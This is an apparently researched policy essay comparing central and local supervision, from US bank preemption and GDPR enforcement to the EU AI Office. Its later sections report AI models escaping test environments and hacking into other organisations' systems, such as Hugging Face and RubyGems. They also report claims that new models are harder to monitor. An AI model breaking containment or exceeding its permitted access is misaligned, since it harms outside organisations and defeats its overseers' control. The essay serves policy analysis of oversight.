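By reducing subprime lending, stricter state laws protected people who would have lost their homes, but they may also have kept others from getting loans they could have repaid. In research that Di Maggio and colleagues review, Ho and Pennington-Cross compared neighbouring counties across state borders and found that tougher restrictions reduced both applications for subprime loans and the number of loans made. Elliehausen and others also found fewer subprime loans in states with such laws. An earlier study by Ho and Pennington-Cross found that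 subprime loans cost less in states with the laws, so borrowers who did get a loan may have benefited.

The 2004 rule also brought some benefits, at least for a while. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) used the rule to study how increased bank lending affects local economies, and found a boom followed by a bust. A study that ended in 2006 could therefore have made the rule look like a success.

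Neither of the main studies measured how much national banks saved by following one set of rules. The savings could be substantial for a bank that operates in dozens of states. But they would justify displacing the state laws only if they outweighed the harm from riskier loans, and nobody has made that comparison.

### Who could inspect and who could sue

On the day it exempted national banks from state lending laws, the OCC issued a second rule claiming exclusive authority to oversee the banks' activities. The Supreme Court then had to decide which powers over national banks the states still had.

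In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), Michigan wanted to license and inspect Wachovia Mortgage, a nonbank company owned by a national bank. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that only the OCC could supervise it. National banks could therefore remove a mortgage company from state supervision, as well as from state lending rules, by buying it.

The *Cuomo* decision of 2009 let states sue national banks but not inspect them. It came after the crash and could not restore the state predatory-lending laws that federal law had displaced. New York could sue under its fair-lending law because that law still applied to national banks, but a state could not sue them to enforce a limit on prepayment penalties that no longer applied to them.

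### Congress's correction

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept the OCC as the main supervisor of national banks but made it harder to displace state consumer-finance laws. Such a law is displaced if it discriminates against national banks, if another federal statute overrides it, or if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers. The third test comes from a 1996 Supreme Court case, *Barnett Bank v. Nelson*. The OCC must apply it case by case, to one state's law and any others with equivalent terms, and must support its finding with substantial evidence. The act also ended the special treatment of subsidiaries that *Watters* had upheld, and it confirmed the states' right to sue.

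Congress also supplied the federal standards that had been missing in 2004. It required mortgage lenders nationwide to check that borrowers could repay, restricted prepayment penalties, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write and enforce consumer rules. States could still give consumers more protection. Ding and colleagues had recommended this kind of federal minimum. The Heritage Foundation considers the new regime itself a threat and says Congress confused government control with financial safety.

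These changes suggest that a federal supervisor can replace state rules if its own rules are as firm or it is willing to be as strict case by case, but that having a federal supervisor is not enough by itself. In 2004 the OCC already had legal powers, experienced examiners and a general ban on abusive lending. Displacing state rules removed specific, binding limits on national banks' loan terms, and the OCC did not use its discretion strictly enough to make up for their loss.

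The OCC also had a reason to be less strict, because it is funded by fees from the banks it supervises and an exemption from state law made its charter more attractive. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both switched to national charters in 2004. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC scored banks more strictly than state examiners did, so federal supervisors are not always more lenient. But the 2004 rule let lenders choose which laws applied to them, which weakened both systems.

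The evidence shows what happened when a weaker federal standard replaced strong state laws, but there was no similar group of banks for which a strong federal standard replaced those laws. The years after Dodd-Frank are a poor substitute for that comparison, because the subprime loan market had collapsed before the act's rules took effect.

### The dispute over escrow interest

The latest dispute is about a much less dangerous product, the mortgage escrow account. Many homeowners pay property tax and insurance in advance into one of these accounts, and their lender uses the money to pay the bills. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on this money, which comes to $80 a year on an average balance of $4,000.

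Bank of America argued that federal law exempted it from a state law. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back to a lower court, which had treated almost any state control over a national bank's powers as forbidden. Judges must instead compare a state law with the laws in earlier cases to assess how much it interferes in practice. In those cases, the Court had struck down a New York ban on national banks using the word "savings" in advertisements, for example, but had upheld a Kentucky law on dormant accounts.

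Courts have reached different results under this test. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second Circuit Reaffirms Preemption of New York's Mortgage Escrow Interest Law* (2026) reports that the lower court again ruled for the bank on 5 May 2026. Two other federal appeals courts had decided that similar state laws apply to national banks. A dissenting judge in the New York case pointed out that a federal lending statute requires lenders to pay interest on some escrow accounts when state law requires it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit on Remand in Cantero* (2026). This suggests that Congress did not see such rules as a serious obstacle to banking.

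The OCC tried to settle the question on 15 May by declaring that federal law displaces New York's escrow-interest law and 13 similar ones, including those of Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands. At the same time, it issued another rule that gives national banks discretion over escrow interest. The OCC could then argue that the state laws conflict with a federal power set out in its own rule. Critics say the agency is reviving the approach that Congress curtailed after the financial crisis (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*). In August, ten states asked a federal court to halt the new rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). The Supreme Court has asked for the Trump administration's views while it considers whether to hear the escrow cases (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

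The OCC set no federal minimum to replace the 2%, but borrowers may lose less than they appear to. One commenter on its proposal submitted a case study of Iowa, which had repealed its escrow-interest law. The study found that before the repeal, lenders recovered most of the interest by charging higher fees for new mortgages, and lower-income borrowers paid more in extra fees than they received in interest. After the repeal, fees fell substantially compared with those in similar states. If the same happened elsewhere, many borrowers would be no worse off without the state rule.

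The OCC mentions the Iowa study in a footnote but says it did not rely on any technical studies or data. It treats preemption as a legal question that requires no evidence of what a state law does in practice. If the courts agree, the OCC could displace a state rule without finding out whether this would help or hurt the people the rule was meant to protect.

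## Whether results from banks apply to AI developers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from banks, because economists have decades of data on their loans, capital and failures. It applies to AI developers only if they resemble banks in the ways that produced the results: local supervisors work near the firms, harm crosses borders, there are many similar firms to treat consistently, supervisors can measure risk, and the rules and the examiners' skills are mature.

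### Where AI developers differ from banks

California's officials are close to OpenAI and Anthropic, and French officials are close to Mistral, but most EU member states have no frontier developer. An inspector in Lisbon would be about as far from San Francisco as one in Brussels, so leaving supervision to the member states would bring little of the local knowledge that nearby examiners had in the American field-office studies. Closeness may also matter less for AI, because companies can easily send test results and system logs. But a distant supervisor would probably find it as hard to judge whether managers take warnings seriously at an AI company as at a bank.

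The spillover argument for central supervision is stronger for AI than for banking. Harm crosses borders more easily in AI, since a developer can release a model in dozens of countries on the same day. When a bank fails, its home government often pays for the rescue, as Ireland's did, which gives the home supervisor some reason to be careful. A developer's home government doesn't face a similar bill if a model does damage abroad.

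The argument from consistency is weaker for AI developers. The ECB needed common methods to keep its teams consistent across more than 100 banking groups, but there are so few frontier developers that one team could know them all. Having so few also makes it hard to say what is normal, so an AI examiner can't spot an unusual developer by comparing it with hundreds of others, as a bank examiner can with banks.

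Risk is also harder to measure in AI than in banking. Banks report capital ratios, and their loans are either repaid or not, so researchers can eventually check whether a strict supervisor was right. There is no accepted measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and the worst accidents people worry about have not happened, so researchers cannot check a supervisor's judgement against them.

American states began supervising banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government in the 1860s. When the ECB took over the supervision of large banks, it could borrow hundreds of experienced officials from national authorities. The AI Office could not do the same, because no EU member state had officials with experience supervising frontier AI. The ECB's takeover is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a new AI supervisor will become competent. But a government that centralises AI supervision now also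 has less expertise to lose than the American thrift regulator had when it moved an office to Dallas and most of the office's supervisors quit.

### Bank supervision is itself in dispute

The comparison also rests on the assumption that bank supervision works. Daniel Tarullo, a law professor at Harvard, doubts this. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), he argues that American supervision tends to fail badly from time to time, even under officials who believe in it.

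Tarullo thinks risk is hard to measure at banks too. An environmental agency can measure the pollution from a factory, but nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure. Regulators set limits on things they can observe, such as capital, and banks adapt to the limits. An early version of the capital rules required no capital for promises to lend that lasted up to a year, and banks then made many of these promises for just under a year. Tarullo thinks the main purpose of supervision today is to catch banks that obey the rules while defeating the rules' purpose. But neither Congress nor the agencies have explained how safe supervisors should make banks, so it is often unclear what counts as a supervisory failure.

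Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, is one of the clearer cases. It had quadrupled in size in a few years, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of its total, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and had given up its protection against such losses. Its reported capital was still well above the legal minimum, because the rules let it leave out most of these losses until it sold the bonds.

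The Federal Reserve's examiners looked mainly at the bank's procedures for managing the risk that customers would withdraw their money, and hardly at how large that risk had become. When the bank's models gave worrying results, the bank changed the assumptions in them, and the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. Customers later withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

These examiners answered to a central authority and worked from San Francisco, near the bank. The American studies of examiners seem to favour this combination. One failure shows that the combination is not enough, but it does not refute those studies.

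Tarullo warns against drawing strong conclusions from such cases. Reports on failed banks leave out the banks that good supervision saved, and hindsight makes reasonable decisions look foolish. He thinks the wider research suggests that supervision has made banks safer, but leaves open whether supervision can deal with serious weaknesses.

Tarullo's explanation for the repeated failures of bank supervision probably also applies to AI. Senior officials cannot easily tell whether an examiner is doing good work, so they write procedures to direct examiners, and the procedures discourage the judgement that makes examiners useful. The outside experts who reviewed the ECB in 2023 had a similar worry. An AI supervisor would have even less evidence to work with than bank examiners, who could at least see the danger at Silicon Valley Bank in a few figures. Tarullo suspects the best remedy may eventually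 be to use AI in supervision.

### Ireland and the one-stop shop

Technology regulation is a closer comparison, though it has far fewer cases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under its "one-stop shop", the national authority where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border investigations, so the company does not face a separate case in every country. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, decides by vote.

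Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator under the GDPR. It both investigates and decides cases, and the European Data Protection Board steps in only if other countries object. In banking supervision, by contrast, staff from national authorities help to investigate, but the ECB decides.

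A dispute over Meta shows how slow this can be. In 2018 people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained about how the company used their data. The Irish authority investigated and largely accepted Meta's legal position in its draft decisions. Regulators from nine countries objected to one draft from 2021, and the board overruled that draft (The Irish Times, 2023). The board also told the Irish authority to investigate further, but the authority sued the board instead. It lost in January 2025 (The Irish Times, *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board*, 2025). By then the complaints were more than six years old, and the authorities had spent two of those years arguing about whether to investigate further. The judges said legislators had wanted the board to settle disagreements about the scope of an investigation too (heise online, *EU court backs EU data protectors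 over Irish regulator*).

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) that the board had rejected 75% of Ireland's investigation decisions in EU cases and had demanded tougher action. The board had done this to only one other country, once. The 75% comes from a small number of decisions, since by January 2023 the board had overruled a lead authority in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases. The group also complained that the Irish authority ended 83% of cross-border complaints with an "amicable resolution", according to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023).

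The Irish authority has a much better recent record. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025 for transferring Europeans' data to China. The other authorities agreed to that decision. The Irish authority concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 43% more than the year before. By the end of 2024 it had dealt with 82% of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority since 2018, according to Irish Legal News' *Data Protection Commission imposed €652m in fines last year* (2025).

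The European Data Protection Board issued no binding decisions in disputes in 2024 or 2025, which it sees as a sign of growing consensus, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. Ireland's regulator may have become stricter, or it may have learned what the other authorities will accept. Either would suggest that a central body can change how a local supervisor behaves, although it took years. But Ireland still had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025, and TikTok and LinkedIn are appealing large fines, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

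Ireland's early caution looks like the leniency that economists predict from home supervisors, since these companies employ many people there and the authority may have wanted to protect those jobs. But it may also have been short of people. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million, which is small for supervising several of the world's largest companies. Or it may have believed that the other authorities were wrong, as it defended its reading of the law in court in the Meta case. The overruled decisions cannot show which of these explains its caution.

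In 2025 the EU adopted a law to speed up cross-border cases. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* says that authorities will have 15 months to complete an investigation, which can be extended by 12 months. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which contains the agreed text, also provides for other authorities to get involved early, before the lead authority has reached a conclusion. Authorities can close a complaint quickly if the company has stopped the breach and the person who complained doesn't object.

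The deadlines cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so the Irish backlog is exempt. In *A missed opportunity for enforcement*, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the deadlines but thought the law fell short of what was needed. The law leaves Ireland in charge of the same companies, so it addresses delay more directly than leniency.

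### Italy acts alone

OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and any EU country could investigate it. In March 2023, after a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency ban on the service. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). No other authority in this comparison got a developer to change a product so quickly.

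Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states then opened investigations, and the European board set up a task force, but none of them has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. Italy reached its decision in November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

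A court in Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI in March 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that Italy had started the case lawfully but should have sent its file to Ireland once the subsidiary was recognised (Advant Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Italy had argued that it could still punish earlier breaches. The other authorities had already handed their files to Ireland.

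A company can therefore change its supervisor in the middle of an investigation by opening an office in another country. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. Nothing in the ruling shows that OpenAI chose Ireland to escape the Italian fine, and Ireland could still penalise it for the same conduct. But more than three years after the ban, no regulator has validly decided whether the launch was legal.

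Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in 2025 because the company failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The ban was still in force in March 2026 and has lasted longer than the one on ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls it a notable exception to the near-total absence of formal enforcement against AI companies in Europe, so other authorities do not seem to have followed. A ban by one country also had less leverage over DeepSeek, which stayed out of the Italian market, than over OpenAI, which changed its product to return.

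Ireland has since shown that a home supervisor can act quickly too. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with more safeguards. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from using such posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently. Like the Italian ban, these interventions came before or during the conduct, and they changed more than the fines imposed years later.

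### The Commission and the largest platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission itself supervises the largest platforms. This is the closest European precedent for the Commission's role under the AI Act. The first case to end in a fine was against the social network X. The Commission opened it on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). One breach concerned X's blue check marks, which suggested that X had verified an account when it might not have.

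The EU imposed larger fines in 2026. It fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in a case that began in October 2024 (The Brussels Times, *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*, 2026). It also fined AliExpress, another shopping site, €550 million for doing too little about illegal and counterfeit products (datalawgy, *DSA tracker #10*, 2026). A case continues after the fine. The European Commission (2026) gave Temu until 28 August to propose improvements, after which a board of national regulators had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide.

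Some cases have taken longer. The Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024, partly over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and reached only a provisional finding on them on 3 December 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged through four of Meta's yearly risk assessments. Other disputes end without a fine. According to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026), Meta avoided one in November 2026 by promising to simplify the reporting of illegal posts, which had taken up to 20 clicks.

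The Commission was faster than Ireland was with the Meta complaints, but the comparison is rough because the Commission can choose its cases, while Ireland has to handle every complaint it receives. Even under the new GDPR deadlines, a cross-border case could take 27 months, longer than the Commission's case against X. In Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), outside experts propose a new EU agency to make the existing digital rules work in practice.

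Politicians press the Commission both to ease enforcement and to tighten it. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have its fine annulled and accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach", according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The same month, members of the European Parliament demanded that the Commission force Meta to change the "addictive" design of its platforms (Digital Journal, *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children*, 2026). Some American critics say the DSA exists to punish American companies. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, points out that nearly half of the companies under the Commission's direct supervision are not American, and that two of the three fines were against Chinese-founded shopping sites.

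A local supervisor may worry about local jobs, but the Commission has to consider relations with Washington because it also negotiates with the United States over tariffs. Its spokesman denied that the X case would affect those talks. There is no clear evidence that this pressure has changed a decision, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the Commission doesn't publish the records behind its investigations. The full decision on X became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

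### Which banking results carry over

The banking result that applies best to AI developers is that supervisors tend to be softer on firms that matter to their own area. Other countries wanted Ireland to be tougher on companies based there, much as federal examiners were tougher than state examiners on the same banks. Italy, which had many ChatGPT users but no OpenAI headquarters, was the strictest. Economic theory also predicts this pattern, although the banking studies hardly tested it. The evidence from technology consists of a few cases without a comparison group, so it supports the direction of the banking results but can't be used to estimate their size.

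In both industries, companies can also gain by changing supervisors. Countrywide switched its licence to come under a lenient federal agency, and OpenAI's case left Italy's jurisdiction because the company had set up an Irish subsidiary. The AI Act prevents this for general-purpose models by putting them all under the Commission. An American system that relied on each developer's home state for supervision would reintroduce the problem.

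Central bodies that depend on local investigators have had trouble in both banking and data protection. The ECB could not make national authorities send enough inspectors, and the data protection board could reject Ireland's conclusions but had to wait for Ireland to produce them. The evidence from the Dallas thrifts that firms take more risk when there are too few supervisors probably also applies to AI developers, because the effect does not depend on how banks work.

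The benefits of having supervisors close to the firms they oversee were measured at small American banks within driving distance of a supervisor's office, so they apply poorly to AI developers. They may still be relevant to a federal or state office in San Francisco, but not to most European capitals. The size of the ECB's effect on banks' risk estimates has no equivalent in AI. Uniform treatment is also riskier when there are only a few developers, because a central supervisor with a mistaken test could misjudge the entire industry.

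The banking studies contain little about speed, which matters more for AI because a developer may replace a model several times during a two-year case. Italy could act within weeks because the GDPR allows national authorities to take urgent measures, even when another country's authority has the lead. Under the AI Act, however, Italy would have to ask the Commission to act against a dangerous general-purpose model.

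## What AI supervisors have done so far

The European Commission is the only authority in the EU that can order a developer to change a general-purpose model, so the staffing of its AI Office matters a great deal. In June 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

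### Staff, money and powers

About half of the office does other work, since the European Commission says its job includes promoting trustworthy European AI. When the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, the two units that check compliance and the risks of advanced models had a total of 71 people. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, slightly fewer than Virkkunen's count.

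Later in August the office sent questions to more than 30 developers. It had about two enforcement staff for each. The European Central Bank considered itself short of staff in 2016, when its supervisory teams had about ten people per large bank. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the 30 developers do not make frontier models and need less attention. If the safety unit spent all its time on ten frontier developers, each would get about four people. They could read what a developer sends them but would struggle to test each new model as well, especially during an incident.

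The planned posts would bring the two units to about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has fallen behind its hiring plans before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The following June, Virkkunen said it had "more than 140".

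The table compares the office with other bodies that oversee frontier developers or test their models.

| Body | People and money | Access to models | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, 71 in the two enforcement units; €46.5 million | Can require it since August 2026 | Changes to a model, withdrawal from the market, fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 staff, 90 of them technical; £100 million at its start | Depends on developers' consent | Nothing |
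| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A draft bill of June 2026 would have given it $100 million a year | Depends on developers' consent | Nothing on its own authority |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | No inspectors inside companies | None, but receives incident reports | Lawsuits for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | A new office for the RAISE Act | None, but receives incident reports | Some rules; the attorney general can sue |
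| National authorities in the EU | Eight of 27 states on the Commission's contact list in March 2026 | Must ask the AI Office for information about a model | Measures against other firms' AI systems |

The British and EU budget figures come from the Center for Future Generations, another think tank, and may not cover the same length of time, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. Still, the British institute has more people and money than the AI Office but no legal powers, while the AI Office has few people to use its strong powers.

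National authorities in the EU are further behind, as the short contact list suggests. When the European Commission announced the August powers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may therefore have a supervisor in one country and effectively none in another.

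Legal powers seem to make a difference even before a supervisor uses them. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried governments, but could then only ask for it. OpenAI volunteered access to one of its own models. Talks with Anthropic went more slowly, and there had been four or five meetings when The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on them. A Commission spokesman then warned that after August the Commission would ensure it got access if it needed to, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By June, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The approaching deadline may have helped, though Anthropic could have had other reasons.

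### Can a single country build the expertise?

EU lawmakers justified central supervision of models partly by the need to pool expertise. The UK AI Security Institute is a useful test of that argument because it serves a single country with fewer people than Germany. It opened in 2023, a year before the EU's AI Office, and by August 2025 it had about twice as many staff as the Office. It had also hired senior people from the leading companies, such as Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind.

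Transformer attributes much of the difference to employment rules. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Its advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British institute can pay more than the usual civil-service rates, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and avoid much of the government bureaucracy. At least two AI Office staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

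Location probably matters too. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe's AI experts tend to go to the United States or to cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam rather than Brussels. A central supervisor could open offices in those cities, just as American bank regulators have offices in several cities, but one that keeps its staff in Brussels loses some of the advantage of recruiting from a whole continent.

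So expertise does not require a central supervisor, at least in a large, rich country that already has an AI industry. France or Germany could perhaps do what Britain has done. Malta and Latvia seem much less likely to manage it, and if all 27 member states tried, they would compete for what Pal calls a very small pool of European talent. The British example is also better evidence about testing than about supervision, because the institute's researchers do not have to enforce a law. Some might be less keen to join if they did. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told Transformer that many of them can focus entirely on advanced models.

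The Commission has partly worked around its hiring rules by using outside advisers. It says its scientific panel has 60 outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. They advise in a personal capacity and sign a confidentiality declaration. The office also filled its vacant post of lead scientific adviser with Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. Outside advisers can help design a test or interpret its results, but they cannot replace staff who follow one company week to week.

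### How authorities responded to the escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

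Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. Supervisors learned of the incident from the victim and the developer, and the AI Office could not demand anything until 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and argue that it shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

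| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends general questions to more than 30 developers |
| 29 September | President Trump and AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 9 October | The EU's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| October | The AI Office sends formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
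| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| December or January | The Commission is likely to open formal investigations |

The August questions were the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission sent them to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an account by the lawyer Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

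OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report. By late November the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

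In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, Stanciuc reported. By then, almost twenty weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. That is quick compared with the first fine under the Digital Services Act, which took two years, but slow for frontier AI.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was as dissatisfied with OpenAI's first answers as the AI Office was, but he has to persuade a judge before he can do anything about them. A court can, however, order remedies that the AI Act does not offer, including the surrender of profits, which Bonta is seeking.

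The federal government took fewer binding actions. The June decision on Fable 5 showed that the government was willing to act against a model, but the government had no settled procedure for finding out what went wrong in a test. The voluntary accord of September does not give any official the right to investigate a past incident.

These responses show who acted first and with which tools, but not which level of government supervises better, because they concern a handful of related incidents, the authorities had different powers, and none of the cases has finished. They also give one reason to doubt the prediction from economics that home supervisors will be lenient. California, where OpenAI is based, took the company to court before the Commission had opened a formal case.

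Bonta may have sued partly because he is an elected prosecutor, and voters may reward him for confronting an unpopular industry even if the state's economy benefits from it. The incident was also already public, so leniency was harder to hide than it would be for an inspector who finds a problem nobody else knows about. The American evidence on lenient state officials comes from bank examiners, whose scores are confidential, so California's suit doesn't directly contradict it.

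### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The Commission's case could fail because the AI Act may not cover the two summer incidents, which both happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research quotes in an analysis of the exemption, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release.

The exemption does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. On a literal reading, a company that deliberately tested its model on the open internet would have to follow the Act, while one that tried to contain its model and failed would not. Legislators almost certainly did not want to reward poor containment, but a court might still hold that a test remains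 exempt when containment fails.

The Commission relies on a broader argument, telling Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company would be in breach for failing to foresee what its test could do, whatever the test's legal status.

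Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Commission's argument therefore seems strongest for a model that a company later sells in the EU, because the company must then be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning, and weaker for a model that the company keeps to itself. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending when a model is first deployed, even if only inside the company, but says that the rules on internal use of general-purpose models remain uncertain.

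Details of the OpenAI incident may help the Commission. Arnold and Llerena say the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. MLex describes both as unreleased. OpenAI was preparing the broad launch of GPT-5.6 around that time. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, the exemption would not cover it, and the dispute would be only about the other model.

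Herbosch, a member of the Commission's scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents might fall outside the law. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report. The duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

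Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its most drastic remedy, an order to withdraw a model from the market, may not suit the problem because it does nothing about a model that is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests checking whether developers keep their promises under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, agreeing to reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Regulators could also specify measures they might require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the fault.

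Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups object that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how a model scored in tests. This seems right, because a clearer law would not help the office determine whether a developer's account of a test is true.

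### The other state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI before California did, in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their complaints are about ChatGPT rather than escaped agents. These states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

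The lawsuits show that states can act against a frontier developer without a special AI law or a large technical staff. Lawsuits may also address this kind of harm better than a central supervisor of models would. A family can describe what a chatbot told their child, and a local court can judge it, without anyone inspecting how the company trained the model. Lawsuits work badly for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

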